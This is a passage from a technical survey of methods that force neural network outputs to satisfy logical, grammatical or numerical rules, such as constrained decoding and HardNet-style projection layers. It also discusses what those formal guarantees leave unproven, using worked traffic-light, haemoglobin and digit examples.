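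The network also learns a probability for each branch. Training weights each branch's ordinary loss by that probability and adds a term that discourages the network from settling on one branch too early. Every branch satisfies the formula, so the output is guaranteed to be allowed whichever branch the network selects. The output can still be wrong, for example if the network selects the green branch for a red light.

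In one of their experiments, the network trained on unlabeled handwritten digits, four at a time. The only supervision was the rule that the first two digits add up to the two-digit number formed by the other two. This rule has 100 alternatives and therefore 100 branches. The network learned to identify the digits with 97.5% accuracy in the five runs with the best validation loss, but the results depended on its random starting values.

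The number of branches can grow exponentially. Twenty rules of the form "a or b", each about a different pair of concepts, expand into more than a million (2^20) alternatives. A circuit avoids this expansion because it can compute the probability of each pair separately and multiply the results. Ahmed and colleagues object that their route-finding tasks would need trillions of alternatives.

### Repair by the fewest changes

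A layer can also choose the allowed output closest to the raw one. Buleshnyi and colleagues repair a yes-or-no output by replacing it with the allowed output at the smallest Hamming distance, which is the number of decisions that differ. They find it with RC2, a program that solves maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problems. The solver must satisfy every constraint, and it treats the network's decisions as preferences, overriding as few as possible.

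The raw output in the example is a traffic light that is red and green but not yellow. Turning off any one of Red, Green or TrafficLight repairs it, so three repairs tie at one change each. Buleshnyi and colleagues give another example with a tie, using the rules "not O1 or O2 or O3" and "O1 or not O2 or O3". The output 100 breaks the first rule, and they repair it to 101, but 000 and 110 are just as close. Distance alone doesn't determine which of the tied outputs the solver returns.

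Weights can break the tie. A natural weight for a decision is its log-odds, which is ln(s/(1 − s)) for a concept that is on with score s. The weights are then 2.20 for TrafficLight, 0.85 for Red and 0.41 for Green. The repair that gives up the least weight turns off Green and leaves a red light.

The repair with the lowest total weight is also the most probable allowed output under conditioning if the scores are independent, because overriding a decision divides the output's probability by the odds of that decision. A solver can therefore find this output without computing Z. Engineers can also choose weights that reflect the consequences of an error. For example, a large weight on keeping Red would favour a red light, as putting Red ahead of Green does in CCN+.

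The solver runs again for every prediction that breaks a rule, and its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of concepts. A system with a deadline therefore needs a stored allowed output to return if the solver runs out of time. This repair is also hard to include in training. Xu and colleagues point out that a logic solver inside a network makes the network non-differentiable, so the usual gradient methods cannot train through it. Buleshnyi and colleagues applied the solver at inference, where it raised accuracy more consistently than CCN+ did.

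### Constrained text generation

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Programs that read this text often require it to follow a grammar, such as that of the database language SQL or the data format JSON. Constrained decoding enforces the grammar by masking. At each step, it sets a token's probability to zero if adding that token would leave no way to complete a valid text, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that widely used software for running language models, including SGLang and vLLM, has built-in masking tools.

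Masking guarantees the form of any text that the model finishes, but not that the model will finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that masked generation sometimes repeats endlessly, more often with smaller models. If a length limit then cuts the text off, the result can be invalid. Even finished text can be wrong, for example when a well-formed SQL query selects the wrong column.

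Rescaling at every step gives different probabilities from conditioning on the whole text. The traffic-light example shows this if a program decides the four concepts one at a time, using the same scores and masking any choice that would make the rules impossible to satisfy.

| Method | Red light | Green light | Yellow light | No traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.445 | 0.286 | 0.048 | 0.221 |
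| Masking, Red before Yellow and Green | 0.630 | 0.216 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Masking, Green before Yellow and Red | 0.288 | 0.540 | 0.072 | 0.100 |

TrafficLight comes first in both orders. Masking reintroduces the order dependence of CCN+, because it fixes an early choice without accounting for how much probability the rules will exclude later.

The distortion can be much larger in text. Özgü and colleagues use an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, leaving 17 allowed strings. If the model finds 0 and 1 equally likely at every step, conditioning gives each allowed string a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. According to a formula in *AdapTrack* (2025), masking divides a text's original probability by the share of probability that it keeps at each step. For 00000, it keeps everything at the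 first step and half at each of the other four, so masking divides the original 1/32 by 1/16, which gives 1/2.

An exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid text if it continued from that token without constraints. That chance is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which restores the correct odds of 1 to 16. For real grammars, computing this chance is intractable because it requires summing over every possible continuation.

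Rejection sampling avoids this calculation by letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts. The results have exactly the right distribution but can take a very long time to obtain. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 attempts were valid. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up the method and keeps the distribution exact by recording beginnings that cannot lead to valid text and avoiding them in later attempts.

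Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked text instead and revise it repeatedly. Each revision keeps a randomly chosen part of the beginning and generates the rest again with masking. The method accepts the new text w′ in place of the old text w with probability

min{1, P(w′) q(w | w′) / (P(w) q(w′ | w))},

where P is the model's own probability and q is the probability of proposing one text from the other. Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the binary example, suppose every revision starts again from the beginning. The method always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move back only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to about 0.27 after one revision and 0.07 after five, close to the correct 0.059. Every intermediate text is valid, so stopping early affects only the distribution. This matters for software testing,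 where varied inputs reach more of a program's code, and the revised SQLite files did cover more code than masked ones.

SHIM, Özgü and colleagues' method, trains a small model to estimate the chance of a valid finish. The small model learns from 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without constraints, using information the masking tool already keeps about its position in the grammar. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask permits, so it keeps the guarantee. On 14 grammars for logical expressions, its fuller versions were on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. SHIM was less reliable on four SQL tasks, and plain masking was closer to the correct distribution on the only one that required joining tables.

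## How are constraints on numerical outputs guaranteed?

Most rules for the numbers in artificial patient records are inequalities, such as the rule that maximum haemoglobin must be at least the minimum. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five generators on WiDS, a medical dataset that includes these two columns. Four of them broke at least one rule in more than 95% of their records. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, tried rejection sampling on house sales data, where every generated record broke a rule, and had no valid sample after 24 hours.

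A layer that repairs each record avoids this problem. Suppose a generator produces a raw maximum of 11 and minimum of 13. On a graph with one axis for each value, the allowed points are those on the diagonal, where the two values are equal, and those on the side where the maximum is larger. The raw output is on the other side, and different layers move it to different allowed points.

### Clipping one value at a time

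Stoian and colleagues' layer accepts any set of linear inequalities, each of the form w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + b ≥ 0. It settles the variables in a fixed order, as CCN+ does. When it reaches x(i), the earlier variables already have their final values, so each remaining rule becomes a plain limit on x(i). The highest lower limit is lb(i), the lowest upper limit is ub(i), and the layer clips the raw value to the range between them:

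x′(i) = min(max(x(i), lb(i)), ub(i)).

If the maximum comes first in the order, it has no limit and stays at 11. It then becomes the upper limit for the minimum, so the layer returns 11 for both. If the minimum comes first, it stays at 13 and the layer returns 13 for both.

As in CCN+, a compile phase ensures that an early choice never leaves a later variable without a valid value. Suppose a second rule requires the minimum to be above 5, and both raw values are 3. If the layer accepted a maximum of 3, no minimum could be both at most 3 and above 5. The compiler prevents this by pairing every lower limit on a variable with every upper limit on it, which here produces the rule that the maximum must be above 5. This procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, is the numerical counterpart of resolution. With a margin of 0.1 above the limit, the layer returns 5.1 for both values.

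The margin is necessary because there is no smallest number above 5. Stoian and colleagues set it to the smallest positive number the computer can represent, but adding that number to 5 in floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 5, so the margin must be larger to work. Avoiding strict inequalities is simpler where possible. The paper introduces the haemoglobin rule with "greater than or equal to" but later prints it with ">", which would forbid the true record of a patient who had only one blood test.

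Stoian and colleagues prove that if the rules can all be satisfied together, the layer's output always satisfies them, and that the layer leaves valid records unchanged. They also prove, for rules without strict inequalities, that no other valid record is at least as close to the raw one in every column. This condition is weak, since it rules out 10 and 10 as a repair of 11 and 13 but allows 11 and 11, 12 and 12, and 13 and 13.

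The compiled list can grow exponentially, as in CCN+, but it didn't in the paper's tests, which had up to 31 rules of up to 17 columns each. In 29 of 30 combinations of generator and dataset, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 records.

The layer also has to work in the original units, because many generators rescale each column, for example to run from 0 to 1. A maximum of 0.4 on one column's scale can then be well above a minimum of 0.6 on another's. Stoian and colleagues therefore convert the generator's output back to the original units before applying the layer.

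### Rules that contain "or"

Linear inequalities that must all hold define a convex set, so the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. Many ordinary rules do not fit this form. In the house-sales data, a house with the zip code 98004 or 98005 must cost more than $400,000. In other words, either the zip code is neither of these or the price is above $400,000, and this "either/or" can leave gaps in the allowed set.

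Stoian and Giunchiglia's disjunctive refinement layer (DRL) accepts linear inequalities joined by "or". Suppose a drug dose must be between 0 and 10 milligrams, and must also be either at most 2 or at least 5. The allowed doses are then 0 to 2 and 5 to 10. DRL moves an invalid dose to the nearest endpoint that satisfies every rule, so 3.49 becomes 2 and 3.51 becomes 5. Near the middle of the gap, a tiny change in the raw output can therefore change the final dose by 3 milligrams. Any layer that chooses the nearest value has this problem when the allowed set has a gap.

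Compilation is harder when the limits are also outputs. Suppose the dose must be at least p and at most q, and also either at most r or at least s. A valid dose exists only if p ≤ q and either p ≤ r or s ≤ q. DRL's compiler derives these two conditions, and the layer enforces them on p, q, r and s before it sets the dose. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the result satisfies the rules for any order of the variables, provided the rules can be satisfied. The layer also changes each value as little as possible, given the values already set.

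A rule such as "at most r or at least s" contains both an upper and a lower limit, so the compiler has to combine it with other rules and then combine the results again. The number of rules can grow faster than any polynomial. When Buleshnyi and colleagues tested DRL on random rules about intervals, compilation timed out once there were more than two clauses per variable. The solver Z3, which searches for the allowed output with the smallest total change, handled every setting they tried. As with Hamming distance, several allowed outputs can tie for the smallest change. For example, if two outputs must be equal and their raw values are 11 and 13, every pair of equal values from 11 to 13 has a total change of 2.

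### A formula for rules that depend on the input

Sometimes the rules themselves change with the input. The highest safe dose may depend on the patient's weight, for example. The ordered layer would then have to compile its rules again for each patient, which Min and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, consider too expensive. Their layer, HardNet, needs no compilation. It accepts affine constraints, written Ay ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs and each row of the matrix A is one rule. Both A and b may depend on the input. The corrected output is

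y′ = y − A⁺ ReLU(Ay − b), with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Each entry of the vector Ay − b is the amount by which the outputs exceed one rule's limit. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so only broken rules count, and A⁺ converts the excess into changes to the outputs.

For haemoglobin, y is (maximum, minimum) and the rule is −maximum + minimum ≤ 0, so A is the single row (−1, 1) and b is 0. With a raw maximum of 11 and a raw minimum of 13, the excess is −11 + 13 = 2. AAᵀ is (−1)² + 1² = 2, so the correction is (−1, 1) × 2/2 = (−1, 1). Subtracting it from (11, 13) gives (12, 12).

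Multiplying the formula by A shows why it works for several rules. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, Ay′ = Ay − ReLU(Ay − b), which is the smaller of Ay and b in every row. Each broken rule therefore ends exactly at its limit, and each rule that already held keeps its value. If there are also equations to satisfy, HardNet solves them for some of the outputs and applies the formula to the rest.

AAᵀ has an inverse only if A has full row rank. This means no row is a weighted sum of the others, so the number of rules cannot exceed the number of outputs. This condition is easy to break. The table below shows what happens to the raw values 11 and 13 when the file also contains limits that both values already satisfy.

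| Rules | HardNet's output (maximum, minimum) |
|---|---|
| Maximum ≥ minimum | 12, 12 |
| The same, and maximum ≤ 20 | 11, 11 |
| The same as the first row, and minimum ≥ 5 | 13, 13 |
| All three rules | 11.67, 12.33 (still invalid) |

Adding the limit of 20 changes the repair because HardNet keeps the value of every rule that already holds. Here that value is the maximum, so HardNet can't change it. With several rules, HardNet therefore doesn't always return the nearest valid point. With all three rules, AAᵀ has no inverse, so the last row uses a standard substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, and the minimum remains above the maximum. The ordered layer satisfies the same three rules.

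Min and Azizan also prove a universal approximation theorem. Suppose the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, and the coefficients of the rules vary continuously with the input. A large enough network with HardNet attached can then approximate any function that obeys the rules, with the average error over the inputs as small as desired. So the layer doesn't prevent the network from closely approximating the right answer, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find that approximation.

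The layer can prevent training from correcting an error. Suppose a network estimates the haemoglobin values of a patient whose true maximum is 14 and true minimum is 10. The network outputs a maximum of 11 and a minimum of 13, and HardNet changes both to 12. Raising either raw value would bring the final maximum closer to 14 but push the final minimum further from 10. With squared error, the two effects cancel and the gradient is zero, although both answers are wrong by 2. Min and Azizan acknowledge that zero gradients can occur, but report that they are infrequent and that averaging over many examples helps. They suggest training at first with a penalty instead of the layer, so that the raw outputs are closer to the allowed set when the layer is added.

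### Answers on the boundary

The answers 11 and 11, 12 and 12, and 13 and 13 are all valid and lie on the boundary of the allowed set. They would be the same whatever the patient's true values were, because the layers use only the raw output and the rules. Each answer also implies that the patient's haemoglobin never changed, though the raw output gave no evidence of this.

In generated data, these repairs produce too many ties. Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, calculate how often ties occur in a model that generates one value, adds a normally distributed gap to get the next, and replaces negative gaps with zero. The two values are equal with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where μ and σ are the gap's mean and standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The same formula applies to the haemoglobin repairs if the raw difference between maximum and minimum is normally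 distributed. If that difference has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the maximum would equal the minimum in about 16% of records.

Soft-Radial Projection avoids the boundary altogether. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, start from an anchor, a point known to be strictly inside a convex allowed set. The layer draws a line from the anchor u₀ to the raw output u and finds the point q where the line leaves the set, or takes q = u if u is already inside. It then returns

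p = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)(q − u₀),

where r is a function that rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Suppose the anchor is a maximum of 15 and a minimum of 9, and r(t) = (1 + t)/(2 + t). The line to the raw output (11, 13) crosses the boundary at (12, 12). The squared distance from the anchor is 32, so r is 33/34 and the layer returns about 12.09 and 11.91. The anchor affects the answer. With an anchor of 15 and 12, the line would cross the boundary at 12.6 and 12.6 instead.

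Different raw outputs always give different final outputs, so the layer doesn't cause the cancellation seen with HardNet. But it also changes valid records. With the first anchor, a maximum of 16 and minimum of 9 become about 15.67 and 9. The layer therefore has to be in place during training, like MultiplexNet's branches. It can never return a boundary point, even for a patient with a single blood test, and can only approach one as the raw output grows without limit.

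### More rules than outputs

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's rank condition. It relies on the fact that a group of rules no larger than the number of outputs is enough to locate a valid point on the boundary. The layer takes each such group in turn, treats its rules as equations and projects the raw output onto them. It discards every candidate that breaks any of the original rules and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. A learned term can also move each candidate along the boundary to suit the task.

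With all three haemoglobin rules from the table, there are six groups of one or two rules. If the learned term is zero, their candidates are (12, 12), (11, 5), (20, 13), (5, 5), (20, 20) and (20, 5). All six are valid and (12, 12) is the closest, so CAffNet returns a valid answer where HardNet's formula fails. Zhao and colleagues prove that this works for any number of affine rules, as long as some valid output exists for each input. The drawback is the number of groups, which can reach 2^m − 1 for m rules. With 20 rules on 10 outputs, the layer may have to check 616,665 groups for a single prediction.

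Pi-net, another recent design, projects onto general convex sets, including sets with curved boundaries. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) explain in *HardNet++* that Pi-net uses Douglas–Rachford splitting, which alternates between simpler sets whose nearest points have known formulas. For the haemoglobin rule alone, the nearest valid point is again (12, 12). In general, the alternation gets ever closer to a point in all the sets but may never reach it, so stopping after a fixed number of steps may leave a small violation.

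### Guarantees that hold only approximately

Nonlinear rules, such as keeping a vehicle outside an elliptical obstacle, usually have no exact formula for the repair. HardNet++ replaces each rule with a straight-line approximation at the current point, takes a step similar to HardNet's, and repeats. The step is

y(k+1) = y(k) − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y(k)),

where J contains the slopes of the rules, r contains the current violations, and I is the identity matrix. The positive number ε damps the step. Without damping, the method can stall, because HardNet refuses to change the value of any rule that already holds.

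The haemoglobin rule is linear, so HardNet could enforce it in one step, but it shows how HardNet++ converges. With ε = 2, the first step moves (11, 13) to (11.5, 12.5), and the second to (11.75, 12.25). Each step halves the violation, so about 0.002 remains after ten steps, and in exact arithmetic the violation never reaches zero.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so the method can reach any tolerance above zero. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the slope of the total violation not vanish while a violation remains. An obstacle can break this condition. In their test, a vehicle at position (x, y) must stay outside an elliptical obstacle by satisfying 0.51x² + 0.91y² ≥ 1. At the centre of the ellipse, this rule's slope is zero, so the rule by itself would produce no correction and the vehicle would stay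 inside the obstacle.

The damping ε must also be greater than L/2, where L measures how quickly the slope of the total violation can change. In the same test, the equations for the vehicle's position make L at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be above 1. Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3, so the proof does not cover the test, and the support for its results is empirical. After 500 steps from each of 100 starting positions, the largest remaining violation was 0.058 in the equations of motion and 0.006 in the obstacle rule.

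*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) turns each inequality g ≤ 0 into the equation g + s² = 0, where s is a slack variable that the network predicts together with its ordinary outputs. If the equation holds exactly, g equals −s² and cannot be positive. The layer solves the equations step by step and stops when the largest error is below 0.001 or after 50 steps. No inequality is violated by more than 0.001 if the layer reaches that error threshold, but this limit is not guaranteed if it runs out of steps first. The convergence result applies only when the raw output starts close enough to a solution, so the network first trains with penalties that bring its outputs closer.

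Wang and colleagues tested DiffSlack on vehicle paths with 40 points and 200 inequalities. All 20,000 test scenarios had a valid path, but only 93.8% of DiffSlack's paths avoided every obstacle, so about 1,240 collided. A collision does not necessarily mean that the solver failed to converge, because the layer represents the car as three circles and smooths the shapes of the obstacles, while the test checked the car's actual rectangle.

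| Layer | Constraints | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered layer | Linear inequalities | Exact | The rules can all hold together |
| DRL | Linear inequalities with "or" | Exact | The rules can all hold together, and compilation finishes |
| HardNet | Affine, may depend on the input | Exact | Full row rank |
| CAffNet | Affine, may depend on the input | Exact | A valid output exists for each input |
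| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex | Exact, strictly inside the set | A known interior point |
| Pi-net | Convex | In the limit | Enough steps |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | To any tolerance above zero | Enough steps and the regularity conditions |
| DiffSlack | Nonlinear inequalities | Within 0.001 if it converges | A raw output close to a solution |

"Exact" here refers to the mathematics. A computer rounds its results, so even these layers can miss a limit by a tiny amount. Engineers can allow for both rounding and tolerances by tightening the rules slightly. For example, if a layer has a tolerance of 0.001, the file can require the maximum to exceed the minimum by 0.001. Any output within the tolerance will then satisfy the original rule. This doesn't work for equations, such as a vehicle's equations of motion, because they leave no margin to tighten. It also doesn't help when an iterative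 layer stops before reaching its tolerance, so the program should check the final output against the original rules and have a valid alternative ready.

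## What exactly does the guarantee prove, and what does it leave open?

The exact layers work in different ways, but they all come with the same kind of theorem. Let x be the input, f the network, θ its weights, S the shield layer and A the allowed set. Then

S(f(x; θ)) ∈ A for every x and every θ.

The proof covers only the layer. It shows that S(v) lies in A for every list of numbers v that the layer could receive. For layers that meet the rules only approximately, A is the slightly larger set of outputs that meet the rules within the tolerance.

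Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) prove a recent version of the theorem in *CASPER*. Their layer handles outputs that take one of several values, such as a colour or a digit. Like CCN+, it compiles the rules in advance and settles the outputs in order. If the value with the highest score would break a rule, the layer adjusts the two scores so that the best permitted value is just ahead of it. Suppose three values score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the rules permit only the first. With a margin of 0.01, CASPER returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The theorem holds for any input, model and output order, provided the rules can all be satisfied together. For the probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues, the same guarantee is that p(y | x) = 0 for every input x and every forbidden output y.

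### Why it holds on unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee assumes nothing about where the images come from, so it holds even for random noise or an image designed to deceive the network. It also holds for an untrained network. Test accuracy, by contrast, describes how a network performs on images like those in the test set. Accuracy can fall in fog, in another country, or when an attacker alters a few pixels.

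Some guarantees for neural networks are narrower. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) builds the rules into the network's weights. During training, a solver chooses the last layer's weights so that the rules hold for every input within certain ranges, which can be set from the minimum and maximum values in the training data. The proof no longer applies if a sensor later reports a value outside its range, or if someone retrains the earlier layers without running the solver again. A shield layer for a fixed list of rules still guarantees them in both cases.

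But the theorem also holds for untrained networks, so it isn't evidence that a network has learned anything. A layer that ignored the network and always returned "no traffic light", with every colour off, would satisfy it too. Nor does the guarantee stop an attacker from making the network report green for a red light, because green is an allowed output. In Konathala and colleagues' own results on Warcraft maps of 30 × 30 squares, where the task was to find the lowest-cost route between opposite corners, all of CASPER's routes were valid but only 12.1% had the lowest cost.

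### What the theorem assumes

The rules must be satisfiable. For a fixed list of rules, the compilers in CASPER and CCN+ check this. When the rules depend on the input, every input needs at least one allowed output. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' tasks, for example, a route may use only the connections present in the input graph. If no connections link the start to the destination, even indirectly, no layer can return a valid route. Compiling the general rules doesn't prevent this, so the program has to detect such inputs as they arrive and handle them differently, for example by reporting that there is no route.

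The guarantee also requires the program to compute the function in the proof. CASPER's theorem lets the margin shrink towards zero, but a program has to use a specific number. If that number is too small, rounding can erase the margin, as with strict inequalities, and leave the permitted and forbidden values tied. A program that breaks ties by taking the first value in the list can then select the forbidden one.

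Finally, the guarantee holds only if programs interpret the output in the way assumed in the proof. C-HMCNN's guarantee holds at any threshold, as long as the same threshold applies to both classes in a constraint. If "stomach" and "gastrointestinal system" both score 0.8, a program that requires 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second will report a stomach without a gastrointestinal system. CASPER's guarantee applies to the value with the highest score. If the scores are 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, a program that accepts only scores above 0.5 will not select any value.

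Later processing can also undo the guarantee. In the earlier example, where a drug dose must be at most 2 milligrams or at least 5, a program that averaged valid doses of 2 and 5 would get 3.5, which breaks the rule.

### Errors in the rules

The layer enforces the rules as written, even where they differ from what was intended. If a rule is false in some situation, the true output lies outside the allowed set, so the theorem guarantees an error. For example, British traffic lights show red and yellow together before turning green, so the clause forbidding that combination would make the shield overrule even a network that read the signal perfectly.

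To guard against false rules in *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote the rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those that held for every annotation in the 22 videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. A shield enforcing this rule would have to misreport anyone who crossed elsewhere.

The check against the annotations also removed a true rule. Nothing can move both towards the car and away from it, but some annotations contained both labels by mistake, so Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule. Those annotations satisfy all 243 remaining rules, so a shield built from the rules would accept them as predictions. Yet Stoian and colleagues illustrate the need for PiShield with several faulty predictions, one of which is a person moving both towards and away from the car. Giunchiglia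 and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete.

A rule can also hold for the training data but fail in use. ROAD-R requires every box in a video frame to contain at least one agent, such as a car, a pedestrian or a traffic light. This is true of the annotated boxes, but if a detector mistakenly draws a box around a tree, the shield must still label it with at least one agent, so every allowed output is wrong.

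Even carefully written rules can permit more than intended. The route rules used with CASPER describe a walk one step at a time and allow it to visit the same square twice. Konathala and colleagues removed these loops before scoring the routes.

### Counting what remains

Even when every rule is true, the allowed set usually contains many wrong outputs. The four traffic-light clauses allow 11 of the 16 combinations, and at most one of these is right for a given image. If the image shows a red light, the clauses exclude five wrong outputs but still allow ten others.

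Most of these ten outputs are absurd, such as "red and green, no traffic light". Three more clauses stating that each colour implies a traffic light reduce the allowed outputs to four: no traffic light, red, yellow and green.

| Rules | Allowed outputs | Wrong outputs still allowed for a given image or box |
|---|---|---|
| Four traffic-light clauses | 11 of 16 | At least 10 |
| The same, and a colour implies a traffic light | 4 of 16 | At least 3 |
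| ROAD-R's 243 rules | 4,985,868 of about 2.2 trillion | At least 4,985,867 |

With the extra clauses, CCN+ can no longer repair the earlier red-and-green traffic light with the absurd output of red and green but no traffic light. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 now give a red light and 12 give a green one. If the light is really red, the rules still allow the dangerous error of reporting it as green.

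Adding more rules of this kind wouldn't single out the correct output for each image. Any output that is correct for some image must stay allowed, because a rule that excluded it would be false for that image. Some images show a red light, some a yellow or green one, and some no light, so all four outputs must stay allowed. A fixed list of true rules can leave a single output only if the right answer is the same for every image.

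ROAD-R's 243 rules exclude more than 99.999% of all possible outputs, but the network still has to choose among the rest. The base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs is a more useful measure than the percentage, because it counts the yes-or-no questions needed to single out one output. The rules reduce that count by about 19, from 41 to about 22.

Rules that depend on the input can guarantee more. The rules of Sudoku alone allow a vast number of boards, but the digits printed in a proper puzzle leave only one, so a layer that enforced both would have to return the solution. That guarantee depends on the layer receiving the right digits. Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on puzzles whose given digits were handwritten, so a network had to read them first. If it misreads one, the correct solution may no longer fit the constraints. CASPER enforced the rule against repeated digits in rows,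 columns and boxes, and about 66% of the completed boards were correct.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q", so it holds whenever P is false, whatever the value of Q. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is why the four traffic-light clauses allow every combination in which TrafficLight is off.

The difference between satisfying a rule and being correct matters most for safety rules. Suppose a driving system must obey the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". If the network misses a pedestrian, its output is "no pedestrian, go". This output satisfies the rule, so the shield layer leaves it unchanged and the car drives on.

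Training can make vacuous satisfaction more common. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits without any labelled examples of the digit 6. Instead, the networks had the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The table shows how four of the networks handled images of 6 in the test set.

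| Training method | Upside-down 6s not classified as 9 | 6s recognized as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no rule | 33.0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The network without the rule classified most upside-down 6s as 9s. Training with the semantic loss stopped the network from doing this, so the rule's condition was always false and the network could satisfy the rule without learning what a 6 looks like. Its outputs satisfied the rule on every image of a 6, but it recognized none of them. A shield layer for the same rule would have changed none of these answers. With Takemura and Inoue's method, which ties each network output to a single logical statement, the network did learn to recognize most 6s.

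If a rule's condition can be checked directly from the input, the network can't override it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle must stop if an object comes in front of it. DeepSaDe passes the input features used in the condition straight to the last layer, so the network can't change them. This works if a sensor measures the distance to the nearest object, but not if the only input is a camera image, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when an object is in the way. The network then has to recognize the object, and the rule applies to what it recognizes.

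### The perceived digit and the written digit

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) formally defines this gap. It considers systems where a network f turns an input x into scores, a function g turns the scores into symbols, and a program p computes the answer from the symbols. Let o(x) be the right answer for x and α(x) the symbols that correctly describe it. The system is output correct on x if p(g(f(x))) = o(x), and symbol correct on x if g(f(x)) = α(x).

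If the program is correct, symbol correctness implies output correctness, but the reverse does not hold. A system that adds two handwritten digits may read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still return 8.

Bembenek and Murray's most extreme example uses XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Reversing both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so the system gives the right answer for every input while misreading every bit. Training on the answers alone can't correct this, because the correct and reversed readings fit any amount of such data equally well.

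The difference shows when someone changes the program. If AND replaces XOR, a network that reads 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s gives 1 for two written 0s and 0 for two written 1s, both of which are wrong. A network that reads the digits correctly would work with the new program without further training.

The distinction also limits what a proof about the program establishes. We can prove that a sum of non-negative digits is at least as large as each digit added. Suppose the written digits are 3 and 5, but the network reads 1 and 2. The program returns 3, which is at least as large as 1 and 2, so the theorem holds, but 3 is smaller than the written 5. Bembenek and Murray say that without symbol correctness, the theorem is only about the "perceived" digits, not the handwritten ones.

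With a shield layer, an engineer can prove from the traffic-light clauses that the system never reports a traffic light as both red and green. The proof doesn't rule out the system reporting a red light as green.

The gap also appears in trained networks, though less often than the XOR example might suggest. Bembenek and Murray trained 100 networks with each of three methods on pairs of handwritten digits, with only the sums as labels. Two of the methods produced 7 and 6 networks that got the sum right at least 30 percentage points more often than they got both digits right. The third produced none, but it produced 10 out of 100 in another experiment, where the two digits in each pair were always the same.

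Satisfying the constraints doesn't show that a network has given its symbols the right meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require the values assigned to images of 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and likewise for images of 1 and 2. Of the 24 ways to assign a different value to each kind of image, 8 satisfy both constraints. Only one of these is correct, and the other seven are reasoning shortcuts. Fixing the value for images of 1 still leaves two assignments that satisfy both constraints, so a separate check is needed to establish whether the constraints determine the meanings.

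Concepts with the wrong meanings also affect the tools that rely on them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formally verifying that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The verifier has to use the network's own concept of a pedestrian, so its result is unreliable if that concept is wrong.

### Is it enough to exclude impossible outputs?

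Defenders of shield layers can reply that excluding impossible outputs is useful in itself and that the designers promised nothing more. Stoian and colleagues formally claim that PiShield guarantees compliance with the requirements regardless of the input, and the theorem supports that claim.

For some rules, the guarantee is all the user needs. Konathala and colleagues mention a system that recommends combinations of medicines and must never include two that are dangerous together. If the recommendation contains no such pair, a doctor who follows it will not prescribe one. The names of the medicines refer to what the doctor will prescribe, not to something the network has to recognize, so it can't misidentify them. The same is true of a rule that the maximum in a generated patient record must be at least the minimum. But a rule against giving penicillin to patients who are allergic to it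 depends on whether the system has a record of the allergy.

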